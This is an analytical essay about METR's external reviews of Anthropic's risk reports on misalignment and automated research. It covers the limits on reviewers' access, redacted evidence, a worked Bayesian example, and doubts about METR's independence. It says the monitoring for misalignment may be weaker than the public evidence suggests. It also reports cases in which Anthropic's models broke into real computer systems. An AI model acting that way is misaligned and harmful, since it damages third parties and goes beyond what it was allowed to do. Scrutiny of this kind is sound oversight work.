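Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it only on the internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out, and call the review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence it presented, but not whether the company had overlooked or left out something important.

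Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the models' training and on Anthropic's safeguards. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because limited capability will protect people less as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is compatible with agreeing that the risk was low. Suppose a reviewer starts out 80 per cent sure that the risk is low, and that the company's methods report a low risk 95 per cent of the time when that is true, but also 70 per cent of the time when it is false. A reassuring report should then make her only slightly more confident:

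(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 84 per cent

With these invented figures, she agrees with the company almost entirely because of what she believed before opening the report.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the published version, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders therefore know that the missing examples were unfavourable, but cannot judge how serious they were. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. If a company did veto a review, the public might never learn that the review existed.

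METR has had more access on other occasions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. But in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on AI that automates research in an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

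Giving a reviewer more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers.

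*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report put the effect at "not yet" a factor of two, while in the private version the company's central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public version alone would have thought the company surer than it was, but this isn't evidence of self-deception, since Anthropic had recorded the uncertainty internally.

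Preparing for a reviewer can itself turn up bad news. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's own search had found three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, and that the company discovered a fourth while assembling records for METR.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw. A reviewer who needs a company's permission to continue has a motive to think well of that company. METR's criticism in October was blunt, so it is unlikely to be simply telling Anthropic what the company wants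 to hear, but its judgement could still be slightly too kind.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators should learn far more this way than they could from one document, but they may become too friendly with the people they are judging, since they will work among them every day. As a partial remedy, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators publish the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Anthropic's redactions in November left those scientists with much less evidence to check.
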